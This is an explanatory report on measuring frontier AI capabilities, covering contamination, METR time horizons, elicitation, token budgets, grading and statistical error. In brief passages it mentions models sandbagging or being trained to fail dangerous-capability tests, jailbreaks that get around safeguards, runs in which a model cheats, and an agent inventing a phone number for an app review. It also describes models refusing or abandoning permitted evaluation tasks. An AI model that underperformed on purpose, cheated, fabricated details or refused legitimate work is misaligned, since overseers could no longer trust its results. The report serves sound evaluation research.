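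Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, give the example of an agent that fails a web task because it meets a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. A human attacker would solve the puzzle in seconds and let the agent carry on. The failure may be a fair result in an ordinary product test, but in a test for dangerous capabilities it is falsely reassuring.

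Contamination, a separate threat to validity, occurs when a model has seen the test questions or their solutions in training, so its score partly reflects memory. The U.S. AI Safety Institute noted that cybersecurity tests are especially exposed because many use published flaws or old competition challenges whose solutions are online. An agent with internet access can also look up the solution during the test. Evaluators can keep questions private or add a canary string, distinctive text that lets developers find the test in their training data and remove it. Human participants can also contaminate a test. Some in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from one benchmark posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

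Keeping the questions secret does not prevent gaming, because a developer can train a model on thousands of tasks that closely resemble a benchmark's without copying any of them. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this is hard to avoid, since any task precise enough for a program to grade is also precise enough to train on. The resulting skill may be real but narrow. For dangerous capabilities, a developer may instead prefer a low score, and could train a model to fail the known questions while leaving most of the underlying knowledge in place.

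A benchmark is saturated when models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. Early in 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Until about then, developers could cite below-expert scores as evidence that a model was not dangerous. A saturated test cannot provide that evidence, but it does not establish that the model is dangerous either, as the laboratory trial showed.

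### The time horizon

A percentage score also has no natural meaning outside its own benchmark. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a measure that is easier to interpret. METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

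The curve is logistic, an S-shape that falls from near 1 on short tasks to near 0 on long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. If a model has a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 1, the exponent for a 2-hour task is zero, so the chance of success is 1/2. A 1-hour task is one doubling shorter, so the chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73 per cent. For a 4-hour task it is about 27 per cent.

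The same curve gives horizons for other success rates, such as this model's 80 per cent horizon of about 46 minutes. If the slope were 0.5 instead, the 50 per cent horizon would still be 2 hours, but the 80 per cent horizon would drop to about 18 minutes, a difference that anyone relying on the model would notice.

The two hours in a 2-hour horizon measure the task rather than the model's working time, and the model may finish in minutes. The figure also depends on the token budget and on how evaluators score runs in which the model cheats.

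Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

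The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but their doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single model's horizon. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's strongest human testers worked on the hardest tasks, a bias that remains untested.

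### Running out of long tasks

METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so it needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Most tasks in its original set took people 8 hours or less. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. With the larger set, the upper limit of the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central figure to 2.3 times.

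By February, METR was describing the larger set as nearly saturated. Understanding AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the set's hardest tasks, which made it hard to set an upper limit on the model's ability. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed 50 per cent of the time lies beyond the data, so the estimate depends on the shape of the curve the researchers chose.

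In March, METR calculated that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50 per cent time horizons by up to 35 per cent and raise their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours, and METR has also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set.

Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive. METR pointed out in January that all its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration, so it is unclear what a horizon of several months would mean. High reliability is also hard to measure. A 99 per cent horizon would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with faults in far fewer than 1 per cent of them, because broken tasks alone could otherwise keep every model below 99 per cent.

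In November 2026 METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a new assessment whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the assessment includes more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks that a program can check evidently does not fully carry over to tasks that need judgement.

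The time horizon is an indirect measure of dual-use risk. It is relevant to threat models in which an agent does long stretches of computer work with little supervision, such as an automated cyberattack, but it is of little use for assessing the risk from a novice at a laboratory bench.

### Two proposed remedies

Good tests are expensive, so one approach is to save them for the models that need them. *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* (Barrett, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) proposes using open benchmarks as a screen. The benchmark questions leave out security-sensitive details, which makes them less accurate but cheap enough to run often during development. Models that score highly would then go to specialists, who can use the sensitive details in private red-teaming. The U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly advised starting with inexpensive tests and moving to more expensive ones if the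 results are inconclusive or suggest a risk.

The plan depends on the two kinds of test agreeing. Barrett and colleagues expected them to agree, and recommended checking this by running a range of models through both. How often a dangerous model scores low on the benchmark matters most, because a low score ends the investigation, whereas a false alarm wastes some experts' time. A dangerous model could score low because the test doesn't bring out its full ability, or because its developer has trained it to fail.

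Screening also saves little work once the test is saturated, because nearly every leading model scores above the threshold and goes on to red-teaming anyway. I think the approach still makes sense for smaller models and for early versions during training, which can still score low. For frontier models, developers would do better to assume that red-teaming is necessary.

Kapoor and colleagues instead accept very few tests in exchange for realism. In their "open-world evaluations", an agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting. People may step in when it gets stuck on something incidental, and the researchers study the record of what it did instead of relying on a single score. Their first experiment had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which involved signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, completing Apple's forms and passing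 its review.

The agent succeeded after two errors, one of which needed a person's help. It forgot where the right login details were and made up a phone number for the review. The run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app accounted for only $25. The agent spent most of the rest checking whether Apple had approved the app. The researchers warned Apple a month before publication that it might soon receive thousands of automated submissions.

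A coding benchmark would not have revealed that risk, because writing the code was the easy part. But this is one run of one task, and nobody can repeat it under identical conditions. Like a successful red-team exercise, it shows only that something is possible. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the agent might succeed on the next attempt. Human help also makes results harder to interpret, and Kapoor and colleagues ask evaluators to state in advance how much they allow and to publish the logs. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has welcomed the project as a way to make evaluations of hard-to-grade work more regular and rigorous.

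The method suits some dangerous capabilities better than others. With the owner's permission, evaluators can let an agent attack a real company network, which is close to the task in the threat profile. They cannot do the equivalent with a pathogen, so the most realistic test is still a laboratory trial that uses a harmless substitute and takes a year to prepare.

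## Drawing out a model's full ability

Even a valid test can give a capable model a low score. The model may have misread the instructions, lacked a tool it needed, or used up its token budget, which limits how much text it can process and produce on a task. Evaluators reduce this risk through elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools, settings or training so that a test shows what the model can do.

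Elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as training it with five to twenty times more computing power, according to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

Some low scores come from faults in the test that nobody could spot from the scores alone. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faulty tool use alongside the models' own mistakes. METR once found that its scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks.

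*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability and lists more reliable elicitation among open research problems.

### The levers

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. Evaluators can remove an ambiguity, use a format that suits the model, or tell the model to plan and split the task into parts. They can make these changes by hand or have another model suggest improvements. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that testing a model with a prompt that works badly on it gives little evidence of what it could do with a better one. The Network therefore lets evaluators use different prompts for different models when they want to know what each can do, as long as they score all the answers the same way.

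Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. More effort usually helps, especially in advanced mathematics, but it costs more and can stop improving results beyond a certain point. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI allowed 16,000 tokens of reasoning per model call. Earlier results had suggested that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, peaks at about that level.

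METR (2024) advised evaluators to use the best scaffold available, with at least a command line, though it called its guidelines reasoned guesses. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether the most carefully engineered scaffold is the best by comparing two commercial coding agents with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. GPT-5 ran in Codex and in Triframe, which has copies of the model propose and rate possible actions before it carries one out.

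Neither commercial product did significantly better than the simple scaffold it was compared with. When the researcher repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent. One likely reason is that companies design these products for users who check in on the work. GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. The comparison covers only two models and mostly software tasks, but it suggests that a simple scaffold need not hold a model back much.

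Evaluators can also give a model more attempts, either by letting it submit several answers in one run or by starting several fresh runs and counting the task as solved if any of them succeeds, a measure known as pass@k. McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmission raised scores on five benchmarks, with gains ranging from 6 points on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath to 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam. On that exam, resubmission added 25 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it did not.

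McFadyen and colleagues divided the tokens for one long attempt among ten shorter, fresh attempts, which helped on some benchmarks much more than others. Success on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42 to 61 per cent, but success on FrontierMath rose only from 63 to 65 per cent, and three of the newer models did worse on it.

These figures are based on a model's best answer, which helps a user only if they can recognise it. An attacker can test an exploit by running it, but a novice with ten versions of a laboratory protocol may not know which is right, so a pass@10 score in biology could greatly overstate how much the model would help. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, a medical benchmark where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

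Fine-tuning goes further by changing the model's weights. Evaluators can train a model on examples of people doing the task, but this may still not bring out its full ability. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives two mundane reasons. The model's best method may be unlike anything a person would do, in which case training it to copy people makes it worse, and the training may need more examples than evaluators have. Evaluators can also use fine-tuning to check for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms.

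Finally, evaluators can test a version of the model without safeguards. If they cannot get one, they can try jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around the safeguards. The International Network asks evaluators to record whether the safeguards were on, which jailbreaks they tried and what effect each had.

Anyone with ordinary paid access can change the prompt, scaffold, number of attempts, token budget and any reasoning settings the developer offers, though usage limits can restrict this. Fine-tuning and removing safeguards require the developer's help unless the weights are public. An outside evaluator with access only to the public service may therefore miss abilities that the developer could find.

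### Tuning on some tasks and scoring on others

Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If evaluators try many prompts on the same questions and report the best score, part of that score is luck.

Suppose a test has 20 questions and a model has a 50 per cent chance of answering each one correctly, whatever the prompt. If an evaluator tries ten prompts on all 20 questions, the scores will vary by chance, and the best will be about 13.4 out of 20 on average, or 67 per cent. Reporting that score would make prompt tuning appear to have added 17 percentage points, but the same prompt would score about 50 per cent on new questions.

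To prevent this, the International Network's July 2026 guidance, which draws on AISI's elicitation protocol, recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 items, which evaluators use to try things by hand and see how the model behaves;
- a tuning set, typically 70–80 per cent of the items, for choosing prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30 per cent, which evaluators don't look at until they have finished tuning and use only for the final score.

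The Network calls failure to keep the final items separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, because the absolute number of items for exploring and tuning is usually what matters. With 10,000 items, evaluators would not need 7,000 for tuning. If a benchmark has only 100 items, keeping 25 for the final score removes the bias from tuning, but a result near 50 per cent then has a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

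The split does not show whether the evaluators tried hard enough. The Network therefore also asks them to record the settings they tried and discarded, and AISI has its researchers report elicitation methods that failed as well as those that worked. Readers can then at least see how many times the evaluators tried to improve a low score.

### Raising the token budget

Until late 2025, evaluators had good reason to keep token budgets small. Models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) examines whether this is still true. AISI and the security company Irregular tested models from before and during November 2025 on private cyber tasks, with limits of 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI also used compaction, which replaces the older parts of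 a long run with a summary so that the model can keep going.

Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates increased roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Progress on hard tasks therefore takes many more tokens, because each doubling adds twice as many tokens as the one before.

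McFadyen and colleagues then tested whether the pattern held outside cybersecurity. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold and much larger budgets than usual. The table compares the largest budget that published evaluations typically use with the study's.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain |
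|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 tasks. McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's data from 71 cyber tasks, in which all ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit.

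Newer models gained more from large token budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more consistently, though they did not always need fewer tokens. Testing with a small budget can therefore underestimate a new model's ability more than an old one's.

### Why a cap cuts off the hardest tasks first

AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time skilled people needed for a task with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks. The tokens needed rose with human time according to a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If one task takes a person 60 times as long as another, a model needs about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. AISI's rough guide is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those figures rise faster than the fitted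 exponent allows, so they are only a loose indication.

To illustrate the effect of a token cap with invented numbers, suppose models use 2 million tokens for every hour a task would take a person. Under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, no model can finish a task that would take a person longer than 75 minutes. An older model that can handle one-hour tasks and a newer one that can handle ten-hour tasks would score nearly the same, which understates the newer model's ability and hides most of the progress between them. With a cap of 50 million, the limit rises to 25 hours and the tenfold difference shows up in the results.

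When AISI raised the token cap on its cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, the most capable models' 80 per cent time horizon, the task length they complete four times out of five, rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The upward trend in time horizons among models released over the previous year was also about 60 per cent steeper at the higher cap. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling time as 40 to 50 days at the higher cap, compared with 67 to 91 days at the lower one.

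The direction of this result is more certain than the 14-hour figure. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published two months after the first budget study, gives the longest task in the suite as 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, a 14-hour horizon is beyond anything it tested. AISI also reports there that without the 2.5 million cap, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons. It kept the cap so that it could still compare models, accepting that the results understated their abilities.

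The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect guide to the number of tokens a model needs. Even under the low cap, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's tasks that take humans eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

Other evidence supports the finding that models perform better with larger token budgets. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate study by Lyptus Research, in which GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its token budget increased from 2 million to 10 million.

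### Where a larger budget did not help

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. METR's preliminary estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon barely changed when METR raised the model's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens. In cybersecurity, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a benchmark of attacks, but brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive work.

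AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. Without a check, a model has little to guide a second attempt. This explanation fits the HealthBench results and much of the attack data, but it does not fully explain the software results, since an agent can easily check code by running it.

For software, the measured gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI reports that performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 25 per cent when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The gains in the table are small because they start from the top of the usual range, where models had already solved most of the tasks they would solve. An evaluator who used only 1 million tokens would still have missed a lot of what the models could do.

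A curve can also be flat because of the test setup, such as a limit on the number of turns or a scaffold that handles long runs badly. McFadyen and colleagues treat weak gains as a result of their setup and do not rule out larger gains with other tools or scaffolds.

### What could a real attacker afford?

One objection to thorough elicitation is that evaluators with enough tokens, attempts and specialist engineers can get a model to do things that no realistic attacker could. If the threat profile describes a lone beginner, a result that took a team of experts a month is poor evidence about that threat. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires methods that both minimise under-elicitation and match the capabilities of potential misuse actors.

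The objection is weak when tokens are the only extra resource. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt at a cyber task cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's hardest tasks cost close to $100. The evaluations were expensive because AISI and Irregular ran many tasks many times, whereas a criminal may need only one success. METR's comparison also suggests that attackers may not need an elaborate scaffold.

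Tests are more likely to overstate what an attacker could do when the result depends on scarce skill or unrealistic feedback. An attacker may not know how to fine-tune a model or judge its advice. In AISI's simulated networks, nobody is defending the system and a failed attempt has no consequences, while on a real network it might alert the owner. An attacker may therefore get only one or two attempts where a test allows ten.

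The usual reply is that costs fall, so an expensive result today indicates what many people will be able to afford later. METR (2026) quotes research which found that a fixed level of capability becomes far cheaper over time, although the best available performance remains expensive. This reply addresses the question of cost well, particularly for open-weight models, which stay available as the cost of running them falls. But cheaper tokens do not make a defended network behave like an undefended one, so evaluators still need to justify the feedback and number of attempts they allow.

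AISI proposes varying the elicitation to represent attackers with different skills, knowledge and computing resources. Evaluators could then report both what a beginner with $20 could do with the model and the most that anyone could get from it. The second result should count for more in a decision about releasing open weights.

### Curves, informative budgets and forecasts

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a curve across a wide range of budgets, because a single score cannot show both what people with few resources could do with a model and what well-funded groups could do. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

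Readers often can't tell what limits a model was tested under. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources on the benchmarks in their study, and 69 per cent gave no token budget. Nearly half did not state how many answers a model could submit.

METR lists several measures that evaluators can read off the same curve, including the score at a fixed cost, the cost of reaching a fixed score, and the gain from spending more. The cost of reaching a fixed score is especially useful for assessing misuse risk because evaluators can compare it with an attacker's resources.

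Irregular proposes a related measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that runs capped at 2 million tokens cost $1 and succeed 1 per cent of the time, or $100 per success. At 20 million tokens, runs cost $6 and succeed 20 per cent of the time, or $30 per success. At 50 million, they cost $10 and succeed 25 per cent of the time, and the cost per success rises to $40. AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget without overspending. That is sensible for routine tests, but here it would miss the rise in success rate from 20 to 25 per cent, and an attacker with one valuable target would gladly pay the extra $10 per success.

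Plotting a model's score against its budget takes the least compute if evaluators run the model once with a large budget, then work out what it would have scored with smaller ones. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends this because the comparison uses the same model, benchmark and run. But this assumes that the model would have worked the same way with a smaller budget. METR points out that an agent told it has a small budget may choose a quicker method, just as a person would plan a day's work differently from a week's. Scores calculated from one long run could therefore underestimate what the model can do with a small budget, though METR does not know by how much.

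Because large budgets are expensive, AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets". Evaluators would raise the budget until the model stopped solving harder tasks, then treat the result as a fair measure of its ability. This would help show whether a low score reflects a weak model or too small a budget. It helps less on the cyber tasks, where every model was still improving at the highest budget in the study. In such cases evaluators can report a lower bound on the model's ability, but not how far its real ability exceeds that bound.

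AISI is also developing ways to forecast the results of long runs from short ones. If a model solves 20 per cent of tasks with 1 million tokens, 26 per cent with 2 million and 32 per cent with 4 million, each doubling adds 6 points. Extending that trend by four doublings gives a forecast of 56 per cent at 64 million tokens. The forecast will be too high if the curve flattens and too low if the model starts to solve a new group of tasks. It is hard to predict either from short runs, because a task that needs 30 million tokens looks the same at 4 million as one the model could never solve. Until forecasts have a record of success on new models, evaluators will still need to check them with some full-length runs on the hardest tasks.

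## Running the test, grading it and estimating error

Once evaluators have chosen the prompt, tools and token budget, they run the model on the tasks they set aside for the final score. They grade each run and combine the grades into that score. A mistake at any stage can badly distort the score, and even an evaluation without mistakes leaves uncertainty that evaluators have to calculate.

Two public documents describe good practice. CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still cited that draft in its own guidance of July 2026. (NIST has since begun to call the centre CAISSI, as in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).)

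The Network wrote its guidance for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks with automatic grading. It covers the steps from choosing an objective to debugging the test, but not how to interpret the results. It also excludes tests of agents, propensities and safeguards, which matter a great deal for dual-use models, though many of its practices also apply to agents. CAISI's draft covers agents and has a section on analysis and reporting.

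### Pilot runs, records and faults

The Network advises evaluators to start with small runs on part of the data. These pilot runs show whether the tools work, the logs are complete and the scores are plausible before evaluators pay for thousands of attempts. Evaluators then alternate between small debugging runs and larger ones until they trust the set-up.

They should also number each version of the test and record that number with every result, along with the model version, the company serving the model, the code, the prompts and the settings. Otherwise, if someone repairs the grading code after testing one model and before testing the next, the effect of the repair can be mistaken for progress between the models. The logs should cover any AI grader as well as the model, and show whether each run was for debugging, development or the final score.

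Some faults come from how the model is served, not from the evaluators' code. Two companies can serve the same weights with different context lengths, or one can store the weights at lower precision to save memory, which may weaken the model. Evaluators can rarely detect this from the average score. The Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps. Private tests of dangerous capabilities have no published scores, so to make this check, evaluators would have to run a public benchmark on the same service.

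### What 6,390 transcripts revealed

Evaluators find many other faults only by reading transcripts. In the study of 6,390 transcripts mentioned earlier, UK AISI gave nine models ten attempts at each of 71 private cyber tasks. It did not name the models but labelled them by developer (A or B) and order of release.

About 30 per cent of model B4's transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95 per cent of the model's messages in those transcripts were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The grading program counted the refusals as failures, so the score gives no evidence of whether B4 could solve those tasks.

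Other models stopped working without refusing outright. They declared a task impossible, asked a non-existent user for help, or summarised their progress and took no further action. Two of developer A's models barely used their reasoning mode, although UK AISI had set it to high. Model B5, one of the two newest, solved 55 per cent of the tasks at least once, but 31 per cent of its transcripts contained a usage-policy warning, so its score may also be too low. UK AISI did not rerun the tasks with these problems fixed, so the size of the error is unknown.

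Nobody can read thousands of transcripts in full, and simple keyword searches miss a lot. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) looked for refusals by searching agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few, but reading by hand turned up clear refusals that used none of those words. They recommend sampling transcripts deliberately, for example successes that took suspiciously few steps, runs that hit a limit, and tasks that the same model sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

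Transcripts can also expose faults in the tasks. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the airline section of τ-bench, the customer-service test on which an agent that did nothing had once scored 38 per cent. They judged 25 of the section's 50 tasks faulty because of inconsistent policies, ambiguous instructions, or database and grading errors. When they dropped these tasks, the share of tasks solved on all five attempts, averaged across 13 agents, rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

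Those two averages imply that agents passed the faulty tasks only about 1.6 per cent of the time. The rate is this low partly because the team began its search with tasks that almost every agent failed. This is a good way to find faults that lower scores, but it would miss a task that agents pass too easily. Evaluators who want an unbiased correction need to inspect successes as closely as failures.

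### Checking an AI grader against people

A program can check a hidden piece of text or run a unit test, but it cannot judge an essay-length laboratory plan. Evaluators often give such answers to another language model, with a rubric that spells out what each grade requires. They use similar AI scanners to look for refusals or other behaviour in transcripts. (Scanners that look for cheating come up in the next section.)

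Kirgis and colleagues recommend developing the rubric on example transcripts, then having people label a separate set not used to refine it. Evaluators compare the grader's labels with the human ones and report how often the grader misses the behaviour and how often it flags the behaviour when it is absent. Overall agreement is a poor substitute when the behaviour is rare, because a grader that misses every instance can still agree with people on most transcripts.

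Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain a dangerous action. A grader catches 18 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the other 980, which is 49 false alarms. It agrees with people on 95 per cent of transcripts, yet it puts the rate at 6.7 per cent when the truth is 2 per cent. A useless grader that never flags anything would agree with people 98 per cent of the time. If evaluators know the grader's error rates, they can correct the estimate:

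true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 2%

The purpose of the test determines how much each kind of error matters. If evaluators want to find every case of a rare, serious action, they can tolerate false alarms, because a person can check 67 flagged transcripts in a reasonable time. If they want to publish a rate, false alarms and missed cases both matter.

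For ordinary scores, the Network mentions prediction-powered inference, which combines many AI grades with a few human ones. Suppose the AI grader passes 70 per cent of 2,000 answers, and people who regrade a random 200 find its pass rate on those 5 points too high. The corrected score is 65 per cent. The margin of error must also include the uncertainty in the 5-point correction, which is based on only 200 answers.

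Practice is often less rigorous than this. UK AISI only spot-checked its scanner's labels and acknowledged that statistical validation would have been better. It found that scanning one message at a time was more reliable than giving the scanner a whole transcript.

### The error in a success rate

With the grades settled, the score is usually the number of successes divided by the number of tasks, n. If the tasks are independent and the success rate is p, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample of tasks to another, is

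SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that solves 60 of 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, from roughly 50 to 70 per cent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

Comparisons between models can be more precise because both usually attempt the same tasks. Suppose a second model solves 50 of the 100. If evaluators treat the two scores as unrelated, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of nearly 14 points and could be chance. But suppose the first model solved 15 tasks that the second failed, the second solved 5 that the first failed, and they had the same result on the other 80. Comparing the results task by task reduces the margin to about 8.5 points, so the first model is probably better.

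The formula for a single score fails when tasks are related. Five questions about the same piece of software tell evaluators less than five questions about different pieces, because a model that misunderstands the software may get all five wrong. If tasks come in groups of m and results within a group have correlation ρ, the effective number of tasks is

n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 100 questions fall into 20 groups of five, and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 33. The standard error for a 60 per cent score rises from 4.9 to 8.5 percentage points.

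Repeated runs of the same task are related in the same way. How much this matters depends on what evaluators want to claim. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice about its publication NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions.

Suppose a model attempts 50 tasks ten times each. It has a 90 per cent chance of success on half the tasks and a 10 per cent chance on the rest, so its average chance of success is 50 per cent.

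| Claim | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on these 50 tasks | 1.3 points | ± 2.6 points |
| Performance on similar tasks in general | 5.8 points | ± 11.4 points |
| Either, if evaluators wrongly treat the 500 runs as unrelated | 2.2 points | ± 4.4 points |

Going from ten runs per task to a hundred would reduce the uncertainty only from 5.8 points to 5.7, because nearly all of it comes from having just 50 tasks. For dual-use models the second row is usually the relevant one, because the concern is what an attacker could do with the model on tasks outside the benchmark.

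### Many attempts, and behaviour that nobody saw

If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has a roughly 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98^100). A low score on single attempts is therefore little reassurance if repeated attempts are easy and failures have no consequences.

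This calculation applies to one task, so evaluators should not use a benchmark's average success rate in it. If half the tasks are impossible for the model and it solves the others 4 per cent of the time, the average is still 2 per cent, but after 100 attempts per task it will have solved only about 49 per cent of all the tasks. Attempts may also not be independent, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time and an attacker can learn from each failure.

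A user who depends on an agent needs to know the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time succeeds five times in a row only 59 per cent of the time.

Evaluators who run a test many times without seeing the behaviour they fear can still set an upper limit on its rate. If that rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. With no events in 300 runs, the bound is about 1 per cent. A rate that high would produce 1,000 events in 100,000 uses. To bring the bound down to one in 100,000, evaluators would need about 300,000 clean runs.

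The bound assumes that the test runs are in effect a random sample of the requests, tools and users in real use. Attackers break this assumption by searching for wording that works. The runs must also be independent. If the 300 runs are ten repeats each of 30 scenarios, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the evaluators have only 30 observations and the bound is close to 10 per cent. A grader that misses half of the cases it should catch doubles the bound. A later section discusses whether a clean record justifies calling a model safe.

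### Wording, chance and scaffolds

Agents' results vary too much between runs to ignore. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, running each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the temperature was set to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness in how the model picks words. Results still varied because the provider's servers process requests in changing batches and round numbers slightly differently.

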